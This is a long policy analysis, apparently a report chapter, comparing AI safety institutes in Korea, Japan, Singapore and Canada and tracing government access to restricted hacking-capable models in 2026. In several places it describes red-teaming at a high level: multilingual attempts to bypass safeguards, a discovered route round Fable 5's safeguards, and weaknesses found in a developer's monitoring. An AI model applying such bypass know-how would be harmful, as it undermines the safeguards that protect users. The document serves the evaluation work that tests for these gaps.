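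Kim Myung-joo told ZDNet Korea that South Korea must quickly acquire both frontier technology and the ability to evaluate models if it wants to join international talks on governing AI. He wants the country to help decide on restrictions rather than only be subject to them.

Recent events partly support his view. ZDNet Korea reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body, provisionally called SAFA, which could start work by early 2027. It would discuss how to test frontier models and respond to accidents. The companies that build these models usually see new abilities first, so they have a head start in deciding what to test. But Jeon Jong-hong, a standards researcher at ETRI, the institute's parent body, says a document does not become a standard just because OpenAI or Anthropic calls it one. International standards also need a public process and broad agreement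 (김).

Britain's institute, CAISI, METR and Apollo Research are leading evaluators that have never built a frontier model. Britain's testers still found faults in GPT-5 that OpenAI repaired, and one METR employee found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. They needed to understand how such models work, but they could learn that by working at a laboratory or by testing other people's models. However, all four are in countries with frontier laboratories, which makes it easier to recruit experienced people and win developers' trust. Their success does not prove that an institute in South Korea could do as well without a frontier developer nearby.

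South Korea's experience suggests that building models does not automatically bring access. The country ranked third in Stanford's count, but by August its institute had not tested any model before release. Kim could fairly reply that none of the Korean models was at the frontier. His argument is stronger for diplomacy than for testing, because a government with a frontier developer would have something to offer when others negotiate limits on AI, even if its evaluators were mediocre.

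A domestic frontier developer could also give the institute experience that it can't get from downloaded models. The institute's testers could examine early versions, follow the training and check fixes before launch. As a shareholder, the state could insist on this access, though Nam's account of the investment plan mentions no such condition.

The same shareholding would make the institute's independence harder to defend, because the state would own part of a competitor to the American and Chinese developers. This would complicate Kim's hope of acting as a third party between the two countries. A Chinese company that received a bad result could point to the Korean state's financial interest, however careful the testers had been.

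Park Ji-hwan, who runs the Korean AI company ThinkforBL, suggests a cheaper way to gain influence. He told ZDNet Korea that South Korea should test proposed standards in real workplaces and show where they fail. He compares this to how doctors used long clinical experience to decide when high blood pressure needs treatment. His company trains specialists in AI reliability, so he has a stake in the idea. But South Korea could start this work with models already available, without waiting to build its own.

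## Japan, Singapore and Canada: three other ways to build an institute

South Korea asked a small team in a state research organisation to test models itself. Japan, Singapore and Canada compete for the same scarce specialists, but leave more of the work to others. Japan's institute writes guides for companies, Singapore gives companies tools to test their own applications, and Canada pays academics and a government laboratory to do research. None of the three appears to have published a test of a closed frontier model comparable to Britain's work on Claude Mythos Preview.

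### Japan: guides first, testing later

Japan opened its institute, AISI, in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. The Cabinet Office and a dozen ministries set its tasks, and it has partnership agreements with five public research and technology organisations. AISI's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), put its staff at about 30 in March, including part-timers. Its six teams cover planning, frameworks, technology, security, standards and the use of AI in industry. Only the technology team's listed duties include technical verification. If the teams are similar in size, Japan may have had no more people able to test a model than the six evaluators at Korea's institute.

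They mostly produce guidance. One guide sets out what a company should check when it evaluates an AI system. Another explains how to attack a system to find its weaknesses, with detailed steps that the institute added after trying them on a prototype. They also produce handbooks on data quality, responding to AI incidents and the job of a chief AI officer.

The institute concluded that companies needed help turning such advice into tests. In September 2025 it released free software and datasets that do part of this for them. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements, and more than 30 organisations take part in working groups on subjects such as robotics and healthcare. A hospital supplier with no safety researchers can make good use of the software and datasets.

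The institute has little record of doing its own testing. It has joined the Network's shared exercises, and in October 2026 it held its first technical workshop with Korea's institute, which 30 people attended (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). But its annual report describes no solo evaluation of a named frontier model. The institute lists "having the ability to evaluate for ourselves" among its future plans. It wants to build an environment for third-party testing and then use it to study how people could misuse frontier models. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, seven months before the one with OpenAI, but describes the agreement only as cooperation towards a trustworthy AI ecosystem.

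### Japan's money and its hiring problem

The Japanese cabinet decided in December 2025 to roughly double the institute's staff "immediately". Yet the institute had 31 employees in Lee Jeong-heon's September figures, which 김 reported, hardly more than in March. Lee's figure may have been some months old, and the two counts may treat part-timers differently. Still, the headcount shows little sign of the expansion. The institute would have needed 29 more people by the end of the year to meet its target of 60, and it plans to have 200 in the long run.

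A lack of money probably didn't hold Japan's institute back. Including the supplementary budget, Japan's related spending comes to about 2.6 billion won per employee, compared with about 600 million won at Britain's institute. The Japanese figure must include a lot besides salaries, but a government that spends this much could afford to pay 30 more specialists.

The institute blames a shortage of AI specialists in Japan and abroad, made worse by limits on civil service pay. Japan gains more AI workers than it loses, and The Asia Business Daily reports that the country is also trying to bring Japanese scientists home and setting up study exchanges with the European Union. This inflow does little to help a public body that cannot match what companies offer. Britain got around similar limits with a special allowance, and Japan could do the same without changing its immigration policy.

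More staff would not solve all of AISI's problems. It calls itself a virtual organisation because its people and partners belong to many different bodies. They follow different rules for handling information, and decisions pass through several layers, which makes it hard for AISI to react quickly. This could be a serious handicap in testing an unreleased model, when a developer may offer a week of access and insist on strict confidentiality.

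### Automated testing in Japan

Another Japanese project might reduce the need for specialists. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), one of the institute's five partners, is developing a system that generates test questions automatically. New questions for every test would stop developers from training on a fixed set (日本時事新聞, *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら*, 2026).

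NICT has working prototypes of two parts. The first, WISDOM-AR, generates large numbers of risky questions, sends them to a model and judges whether the answers are abusive or would help someone commit a crime. In one trial, it asked for an email that would deceive people in the name of an invented authority. A publicly available model wrote a text that could have been used for investment fraud, and WISDOM-AR flagged it as likely to cause financial harm. The second part, WISDOM-CE, checks a model's statements for errors against a large collection of web pages. It found that a foreign model had misstated the plot of Momotaro, a folk tale that almost every Japanese child knows.

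A foreign developer would be unlikely to look for errors about Momotaro. Those errors are harmless, but the same method could catch errors about Japanese law or medicine. NICT has about 20 years of Japanese web data, and few other countries could quickly assemble a comparable collection. However, the prototypes are designed to find bad answers, not to measure whether a model could carry out a long attack on a network, and someone still has to check that the automatic judge is right.

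The communications ministry has requested about 46 billion yen for the system in the next fiscal year, several times Lee's figure for Japan, though the finance ministry may cut this. NICT's partners are Preferred Networks, which develops Japanese language models, and Sakura Internet, a cloud company that sells access to Japanese and foreign models. Sakura hopes to start using the system next fiscal year. Preferred Networks will build a future model into it, and NICT helped with the safety evaluation of the company's latest model. A foreign developer that got a bad score could fairly object that a competitor had helped to build the system that scored it. The partners have not announced which models they will test or how much they will publish.

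### Japan's purchasing rules

Japan's government influences suppliers most directly through what it buys. In May 2025 the Digital Agency, which runs the government's shared IT systems, issued a guideline on buying and using generative AI. Each ministry has to appoint a chief AI officer and assess the risk of each planned use, for example by asking whether the public will use the system directly and whether an official will check its output. The guideline includes checklists of what to require from a supplier before signing and what to put in the contract. High-risk projects go to an expert advisory board.

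This takes very few frontier specialists. A purchasing officer who doesn't know how to get round a model's filters can still ask a supplier for test results, a promise to report incidents and a clause on how it may use government data. Japan's institute helps run the panel that updates the government's general guidelines for AI businesses, and the checklists draw on those guidelines, so a handful of experts can influence many contracts.

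But a ministry that relies on suppliers' answers learns only what the suppliers choose to test and disclose. It would need its own evaluators, or ones it trusts, to catch false or careless answers. Purchasing rules also apply only to companies that want to sell to the government. A company could give Japanese ministries a carefully restricted service and sell a riskier one to everyone else. The Japanese government is also just one of a frontier developer's many customers, and the developer would probably adjust its contract terms before it changed how it trains a model.

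Japan's present AI law lets the government investigate and give guidance but not issue binding orders. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 11 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would require companies with models above a certain level of performance to take safety measures, backed by orders and penalties. Officials enforcing such a law would need to know whether a company's measures work, so the institute's lack of testing capacity would become a much bigger problem than it is now.

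### Singapore: tests that companies run themselves

Singapore started earlier than any of these institutes. In 2022 its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched AI Verify, a testing framework with accompanying software. A company uses the software to measure properties such as a system's fairness and robustness, and answers questions about how it manages the system, with documents as evidence. It does this on its own computers, so it doesn't have to give the government its model or data. In 2023 IMDA made the software open-source and set up a foundation to maintain it, with Google, IBM and Microsoft among the foundation's leading members.

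AI Verify suited systems that sort or predict, such as those that score loan applications. Chatbots needed a different kind of test because users can ask them anything and the answer can change each time. In 2024 the foundation released a second tool, Project Moonshot, to run benchmarks and adversarial tests on language models.

The 2026 starter kit moves further towards ordinary business use by explaining how to test applications built on language models, rather than the models themselves. For example, a clinic that uses a frontier model in an assistant for answering patients' questions can test whether the assistant invents medical facts, produces harmful content, reveals another patient's data or obeys a malicious instruction. These tests require only the finished application, so neither the clinic nor the Singapore government needs the developer's consent, the model's weights or a version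 without safeguards.

Nobody in Singapore has to use any of these tools. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in the twenty middle-power jurisdictions they studied were in binding law, so a voluntary approach is not unusual. The best evidence of use is a 2025 pilot in which 17 organisations that had already deployed generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing companies. Their experience informed the starter kit. But organisations that volunteer for a pilot are probably more careful than average, and the pilot is weak evidence of how many others have adopted the methods since.

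Singapore's safety institute, which is separate from AI Verify, is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The government set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million and gave it the safety role in 2024. That money also covers research on privacy and other subjects, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI safety. The institute draws on academics from Singapore's universities, while IMDA staff handle much of the policy and international work, so its headcount is hard to compare with those of the British and Japanese institutes.

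### What Singapore's multilingual testing found

Singapore has specialised in testing models in languages other than English, partly by recruiting participants from neighbouring countries. In the first round of its AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, in late 2024, participants from nine Asian countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four models and found them in both English and the participants' own languages. The event has continued, and AISI took part in January 2026 along with Japanese security companies. Participants do not need to be frontier specialists, because a Thai or Indonesian sociologist may notice an insult that a highly skilled machine-learning engineer from elsewhere would miss.

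In June 2025 Singapore's institute published the detailed results of a larger test it ran with other members of the Network. The testers gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Korean, Japanese, Malay, Farsi and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm, so a good result in English did not guarantee one in another language.

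The testers also compared human reviewers with language models that graded the answers automatically. The models were more reliable in some languages than in others. This matters a lot for anyone hoping to replace specialists with software, including NICT, because a grader that works well in English could pass harmful answers in Korean. No one would know unless Korean speakers checked a sample. Literal translation also caused trouble, because a prompt may no longer make sense or seem threatening outside the culture it came from.

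Both models were old by publication and neither was at the frontier, so the results are more useful as a lesson in method than as a judgement on current chatbots. They do support Korea's view that it has something to offer developers in its own language, though Singapore has shown that a small state can organise such work for ten languages at once.

Singapore lacks a way to learn about dangers that don't appear in ordinary use. A bank's assistant could pass every test in the starter kit even if its underlying model could break into the bank's network. If a supplier failed the tests, a customer might choose another, but no official could order a fix based on that result alone.

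### Canada: training researchers and losing them

Canada has the strongest research tradition of the three. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, June 2026) names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton as founders of modern AI and describes the country as home to one of only a handful of frontier model companies. That description is generous, because the company, Cohere, is below Schwab and colleagues' computing threshold.

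All three men kept their university posts in Canada, but two also worked for Google. Hinton joined the company in 2013, and Sutton led an office that DeepMind opened in Edmonton in 2017 and closed in 2023. Many of the people they trained left Canadian academia altogether. Ilya Sutskever, who did his doctorate under Hinton in Toronto, co-founded OpenAI. According to the strategy itself, "too much Canadian innovation is captured and scaled elsewhere".

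The figures on departures are only suggestive. For *Reversing the Brain Drain* (2018), Zachary Spicer, Nathan Olmstead and Nicole Goodman used LinkedIn profiles to trace science and engineering graduates of 2015 and 2016 from three leading Canadian universities. A quarter were working abroad, mostly in the United States. The share was about 30 percent for computer science and 66 percent for software engineering. Those graduates left before the current AI boom, and few worked on AI safety. Canada still had a net loss of AI workers in 2025, according to Stanford's more recent index.

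Canada has responded mainly by paying for research posts. The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme, which began in 2017, gives leading academics long-term funding at universities linked to three national institutes: Mila in Montreal, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the programme, had appointed more than 100 chairs before the new AI strategy promised about 70 more. Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, said she wanted to ensure "that we're retaining talent here" and that researchers had the resources they needed.

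The programme has clearly helped to maintain a large research community. Whether it keeps people who would otherwise have left is harder to establish from the number of appointments, because some holders might have stayed without one. It also supports professors, whereas the 2018 figures cover graduates at the start of their careers. A professor who stays in Montreal and trains ten students for laboratories in California still benefits Canada, because some of those students will stay or return, but the benefit is smaller than the number of chairs suggests.

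### How Canada divides the work

The Canadian government built its safety institute around these researchers. According to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), when the government announced the institute in November 2024, it put the federal innovation department in charge and split the research between two bodies. CIFAR runs an academic programme, and the National Research Council, a state research body, works on the government's priorities, such as cybersecurity and national security.

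This division lets academics contribute without becoming civil servants, taking a pay cut or giving up the right to publish. It also lets the government keep sensitive work among people it has cleared. In November 2025, CIFAR announced that its side had set up research networks on fake evidence in court cases and on the unequal performance of AI across languages. Courts need help with fake evidence now, and neither topic requires a model that only three companies possess.

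The drawback is that professors choose problems they can publish on and work on them for years. If a developer offered one week of access to a new model starting next Monday, the institute would need people who could set aside all their other work, but university staff have students to teach. Many academics in the field also advise AI companies or hope for grants from them, so the institute would have to check for conflicts of interest for each evaluation.

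The institute shares its initials, CAISI, with the American center, which has caused some confusion. OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) adds the country to tell them apart. Several governments have dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, but Canada was still using the original name in October 2026.

The institute began with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is close to the budget of Korea's institute. The 2026 strategy promises another C$50 million to follow emerging risks, do technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". It also sets aside C$130 million to turn AI research into businesses, and announces a Canada Trusted AI Certification programme to help buyers recognise trustworthy products. The certificate will not mean much unless somebody tests those products, and the strategy's key actions do not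 assign that job to the institute.

Canada does not yet seem to have a team that can do Britain's kind of testing. On 13 October 2026 the two countries renewed a partnership first announced in 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) describes it as combining Canada's strengths in research with Britain's expertise in testing and evaluation, which is a fair summary. The two countries will exchange information regularly and send sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, but they will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Canada would benefit most from the exchanges, because a researcher who already understands the theory could learn elicitation in London within months.

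### Which design needs the fewest frontier specialists?

Singapore's approach gets far more out of each specialist's time than Japan's or Canada's. Its specialists design a testing kit that hundreds of companies can then run. Suppose designing a kit takes 200 weeks of expert work. An institute that tested applications itself, at two weeks each, would use the same amount of time on the first 100. Each further application would take another two weeks, while the kit would need almost no more of its designers' time until they had to update it.

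| Country | What specialists must do | Who can do the rest | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Write guides, build and check automated tests | Companies and purchasing officers | A supplier has met the government's conditions |
| Singapore | Design and update tests of applications | Companies and commercial testers | An application is safe enough for a particular use |
| Canada | Most of the research | Few others | A new method works, or a particular risk is real |

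The saving comes partly from asking an easier question, because a company can find out whether its chatbot leaks data without knowing what a skilled attacker could do with the model. Singapore's kit also moves some of the work to commercial testers. They cost money and may want to please their clients, but the skills they need are closer to those of ordinary software testers, and far more people have these skills than can draw out a frontier model's best performance.

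Japan could come close to Singapore in how little it relies on scarce researchers if its automated system works, since writing and grading the questions would take little labour. For now, it is spending heavily on a prototype while trying to hire a staff the size of Britain's. Its purchasing rules are cheaper and more proven, and other middle powers could copy them within a year. Canada's design relies most on scarce researchers, but many of them already live there and have jobs they like, so the institute needs only part of their time. A country without an institute like Mila or the Vector Institute would not have this advantage.

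A team like Britain's is still needed to test whether an unreleased model can break into a network, but these designs could make such a team more useful. If Korean companies and ministries properly translated Singapore's methods and used them to test their own applications, Korea's six evaluators could spend most of their time on the tests that only specialists can run.

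## Who was allowed to use Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Even skilled specialists need access to a model to test it, and in 2026 two of the most capable hacking models were closed to nearly everyone. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it had vetted. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards for security work. Several governments got access to one or both, but mostly to protect their own networks. Only American and British bodies appear to have tested Mythos to judge how dangerous it was.

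### Using a model and judging it

An agency with defensive access uses the model to find flaws in its own software, then repairs them. An evaluator gives the model tasks of known difficulty and records how far it gets, to judge what an attacker could do with it. Both might use the same model and even the same account, but they learn different things. A bank that finds forty flaws in its payment system has learned a lot about that system, but it still can't tell how the model compares with the previous one or whether the model could get through a defended network, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find.

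Digital Today reported on 12 June that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), the state body that responds to cyber incidents, had started testing GPT-5.5-Cyber. KISA wanted to know whether the model could help Korean companies find and respond to threats, which is closer to a product trial than to an evaluation of the model's dangers. One official left open the possibility of separate red-team tests, in which staff play the attacker.

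### From April to early June

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April alongside Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Britain's institute also received the model and published its evaluation within a week.

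US agencies got access despite a bitter dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). But by mid-April the White House was discussing federal use of Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* lists the National Security Agency (NSA) among the roughly 50 organisations that had the model later that month.

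Most other governments had to wait. On 29 April, South Korean lawmaker Lee Haemin complained that Britain had gained access through its safety institute while South Korea could not join Glasswing (The Asia Business Daily, *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*). About a day later, news emerged that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies.

Access widened in May. Chatham House reports that OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to its cyber model, and that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after talks. Anthropic also reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, though a briefing is much less than access. On 26 May, South Korea's science ministry joined OpenAI's access programme after the company's strategy chief visited, and KISA obtained GPT-5.5-Cyber.

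On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos. It did not name them, but the Financial Times identified fifteen of the countries, including Britain, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*. Many of the new partners supplied power, water, healthcare or communications, so a country's place on the list doesn't show that its government could use the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that two public bodies, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, did get access.

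KISA's access was less clear. On 3 June a ministry official told The Korea Times (2026) that the agency had joined Glasswing and "secured access" to Mythos. Nine days later, according to Digital Today, KISA had finished the paperwork on Anthropic's security requirements and was waiting for an answer. KISA may not have used the model before the US government intervened that same day.

### The June cut-off

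SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, had invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, but it was the first to lose access to Mythos. According to WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* (2026), the White House asked Anthropic to remove the company soon after the June expansion because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately. SK Telecom denies the ties. It earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there, though its parent group does a lot of business there.

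On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. It also released Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards, to the public. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions no exception for allies. Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but presumably its staff lost access too.

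Anthropic wrote that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company believed the cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. WIRED's sources say the SK Telecom dispute had already damaged the White House's trust in Anthropic. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) cites a third explanation, from the news site Semafor, that a group linked to China had gained access to the model. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws that, according to Amazon's report, Fable 5 had found. If so, the technical case for the order was weak, and a foreign government could hardly have predicted it by studying the model.

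On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, ending a legal ban that had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign defenders had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the model was back only for American organisations and that the company was still coordinating with the government over its international partners.

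The length of the additional wait probably varied. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), describes Mythos 5.1 as open only to some verified US organisations until 6 October. Anthropic then let security teams apply for it at three levels of access, with fewer safeguards and stricter identity checks at each higher level. Individuals can apply for the lowest level, which covers defensive work, but only organisations can get the level that covers simulated attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes similar access to the newest version. An agency such as KISA can now apply through an ordinary procedure, although Anthropic still decides which applicants to approve.

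The table shows the main public bodies that obtained or were promised access.

| Public body | Model | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| NSA (United States) | Mythos Preview, by April | Defensive use, under Glasswing |
| CAISI (United States) | Fable 5's old and new safeguards, June | Evaluation |
| Britain's institute | Mythos Preview, April; Fable 5's safeguards, before launch | Evaluation |
| European Commission | GPT-5.5-Cyber, agreed by early June | Probably defensive use |
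| ENISA (EU) and NATO | Mythos Preview, June | Defensive use |
| KISA (South Korea) | GPT-5.5-Cyber, by June; Mythos Preview, promised in June | Defensive use |

South Korea's AI safety institute is not in the table. The government chose its internet security agency, KISA, for both programmes, which made sense for protecting networks. KISA had already worked with a Korean company on a simulated attack using Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary Anthropic model, and found seven vulnerabilities. But the institute's evaluators would benefit from KISA's access only if the two bodies worked together. KISA could ask OpenAI whether the institute could run some of its own tests through KISA's account. The June order did not cover OpenAI's models, so KISA presumably kept access to GPT-5.5-Cyber throughout, which is a good reason to have more than one supplier.

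South Korea's main response was to build its own model. *앤트로픽이 당긴 방아쇠…막오른 국산 AI 보안 경쟁* (이, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae-myung said the country should prepare on the assumption that access will be cut off. The science ministry offered one team 256 B200 processors for ten months to develop a security model, and groups led by SK Telecom and Naver Cloud applied. The processors amount to 32 servers, while the safety institute has five. The ministry hopes to make the model open-source, which would let attackers use it too. As the funder, the ministry could require the team to let the institute test the model before release, without needing permission from the US government or US AI companies.

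### Who decides

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their partners, but the US government can overrule them. The best evidence is the June order and the Commerce Department's letter two weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that adequate safeguards now existed for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. GovCon Wire notes that the department did not say how many partners it meant or how it had chosen them. A government in Seoul or Ottawa therefore doesn't know how to qualify.

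The evidence for Washington's earlier role is weaker but fairly consistent. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* relies on Bloomberg's account of one anonymous official, who cited security and computing capacity. Officials apparently feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users. Anthropic told Axios that "compute is not a constraint", but confirmed that it was discussing additional partners with the government (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the June expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the government, among others.

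The Washington Post, however, reported that Anthropic had widened access beyond what the US government had approved, according to Financial News' *Did the U.S. government’s export restrictions on Anthropic’s model* (2026). Both accounts could be true if officials agreed to an expansion without approving every name. Either way, the government seems to have had some power to approve access before it issued any formal order.

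Less is known about OpenAI, and no similar account has emerged of who received GPT-5.5-Cyber. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so the government's interest went beyond its quarrel with Anthropic.

Other safety institutes found out about the June restrictions too late to prepare. Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, reports that delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to US government information before similar actions, but not for a say in the decisions. Kim Myung-joo, who heads Korea's institute, warned that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

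### What American testing gives other governments

The US government has meanwhile been arranging more access for itself. On 3 August the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, says the White House had not published the document, the measures testers would use or a starting date. The next day, according to Money Today, officials discussed the plan with executives from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies. Before releasing a closed model that posed serious national security risks, developers would give government testers up to 30 days to measure its hacking ability. The officials and executives also discussed exempting open-weight models, which other governments can usually test only after release.

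CAISI already tests unreleased models under agreements with Anthropic and four other companies. After the June dispute, Anthropic also promised to give US officials early access to models and safeguards, lend staff during tests and provide computing power. It promised to tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and send them its threat reports before publication. Anthropic hopes this will become a template for global coordination, but it made none of these promises to any other government.

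Foreign governments will benefit indirectly from this testing. If CAISI finds a flaw in a safeguard and the developer fixes it, users in Korea are safer too. But unless someone shares the results with a foreign government, it cannot use them to decide whether its banks should adopt a model.

The 30-day period may also make it easier for other countries to test models before release. Developers have often given outside testers only a week or so, partly because they want to launch. If a developer has to wait for American testers anyway, it loses little by letting a British or Korean team work at the same time. Thirty days would just about cover the 20 business days described as appropriate in the EU's code of practice. Permission would then be the obstacle, because after June a developer would probably ask Washington before giving an unreleased model to a country that had not had one before.

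### Do middle powers have agency?

On 3 June, nine days before the cut-off, Chatham House wrote that middle powers could either align with a superpower or coordinate with one another. A country that aligns itself offers American or Chinese companies things like public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for advanced models. This has merit because the next big advance in hacking ability will probably come from the US or China. But Chatham House doubts that alignment would guarantee access in a crisis.

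It favours coordination, which it says "leads to agency". Middle powers would use their existing contacts to share information about threats and support cross-border rapid-response teams. They would bargain as a group, appealing to the interest they share with the companies in customers' trust and in preventing disruption to whole systems. Countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and Britain would host private channels for emergencies.

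The cut-off soon proved Chatham House right about alignment. South Korea is an American ally, its largest carrier had invested in Anthropic and its security agency had completed the paperwork, but none of this helped when the order came. The order also exposed a weakness in the case for coordination. Trust and stability are good arguments to use with a company, but Anthropic hardly needed persuading, since it disagreed with the order and wanted its customers back. The US government made the decision, and it loses much less than Anthropic does when a foreign customer leaves.

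Coordination could still have helped in smaller ways. KISA and ENISA might have learned what was happening sooner through a shared channel, and countries that had used Mythos could have passed on the flaws they had found. Glasswing partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and a country without the model needs to know about the ones in its own software much more than it needs the model. This kind of help seems to me too modest to call agency, but it would protect people.

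### What they can offer in return

Access to a large market is a weak incentive, though it is the most obvious one to offer. Developers already sell their ordinary products in Korea and Europe, and they deliberately restrict models like Mythos to a small group, so a country that promises more sales is offering something they have chosen to forgo. Market access would matter more if a government made the sale of ordinary products depend on early testing.

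Few other countries have South Korea's strength in chips. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, told Nam that no advanced model can run without semiconductors and that South Korea should use this strength to become a trusted partner. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make the memory that AI processors need, were among the companies that received Mythos, according to Business Today (2026). They may have received it because they are important suppliers or because an attack on them would do a lot of damage.

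A threat to withhold memory chips would be hard to believe, because it would hurt South Korea's own exporters first and invite retaliation. A promise of reliable supply is more realistic, but the government would be granting a very large favour in exchange for a few weeks' access to a model. The chip industry also does business in China, and such ties made American officials suspicious of SK Telecom. Lim expects that only countries with extremely rigorous cybersecurity will qualify as trusted, so better security may be more useful than another chip deal.

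Data centres have a similar problem. Chatham House sees only a weak link between hosting AI infrastructure and defending against cyberattacks. Data centres might have helped in April, when officials worried that Anthropic was short of computing power. A country that supplied computing power for its own defenders would have answered that objection, but not the objection about security.

Security intelligence is more promising because developers and the US government both want it. KISA monitors attacks around the clock, handles data breach reports, and has set up an AI security division and a vulnerability centre (방, 2026, *KISA 원장 "AI 대전환 맞아 새로운 보안 위협 직면"*). It can tell developers how criminals are misusing their models in South Korea, which they may not be able to see from their own logs. But this information is most valuable when it is fresh and secret, so the security services may not want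 to share it with a foreign company.

Testing in other languages is probably the best thing an institute as small as Korea's can offer developers. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales because of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, so developers have a strong reason to find the next one before launch. Singapore's joint tests showed that safeguards can work less well in some languages than in others, and Korean testers are well placed to look for such gaps.

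They could start without an agreement. In June Anthropic announced a scheme for security researchers to report ways of getting Fable 5 to help with hacking. It also proposed judging each method by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A Korean prompt that worked on the first try across several kinds of attack would score high on at least two of these criteria. A few reports like that would give Anthropic a practical reason to send the institute its next model before launch.

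## What the international network of institutes gives its members

In a joint test by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Korean testers found that some attacks on a model's safeguards work better in Korean than in English. The Network links the testing bodies of ten members and has included South Korea from the start. It has taught its members a good deal about running tests together, but it has no models of its own to offer them.

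### From "safety" to "measurement"

The Network's ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Governments agreed to form it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the institutes first met in San Francisco that November. The United States was the first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The members then prioritized work on fake content made with AI, tests of general-purpose models, and risk assessments.

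American policy soon changed, and in June 2025 the US institute became CAISI, replacing "safety" in its name with "standards and innovation". Kim Myung-joo, the head of Korea's institute, told Yoo in October that cooperation among the ten members remained strong despite the American changes. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego that December, it also dropped "safety" from its name. Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same meeting, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

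The United States now does less of the joint testing. It helped run the first exercise, contributed analysis to the second and did not take part in the third, although the testers used software that CAISI had written. It is still a member, though, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST, published the members' list of agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The Network has narrowed its work to the science of measuring what models can do. The narrower scope makes it easier for Washington to stay, which is presumably one reason the other members accepted it.

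### The joint tests

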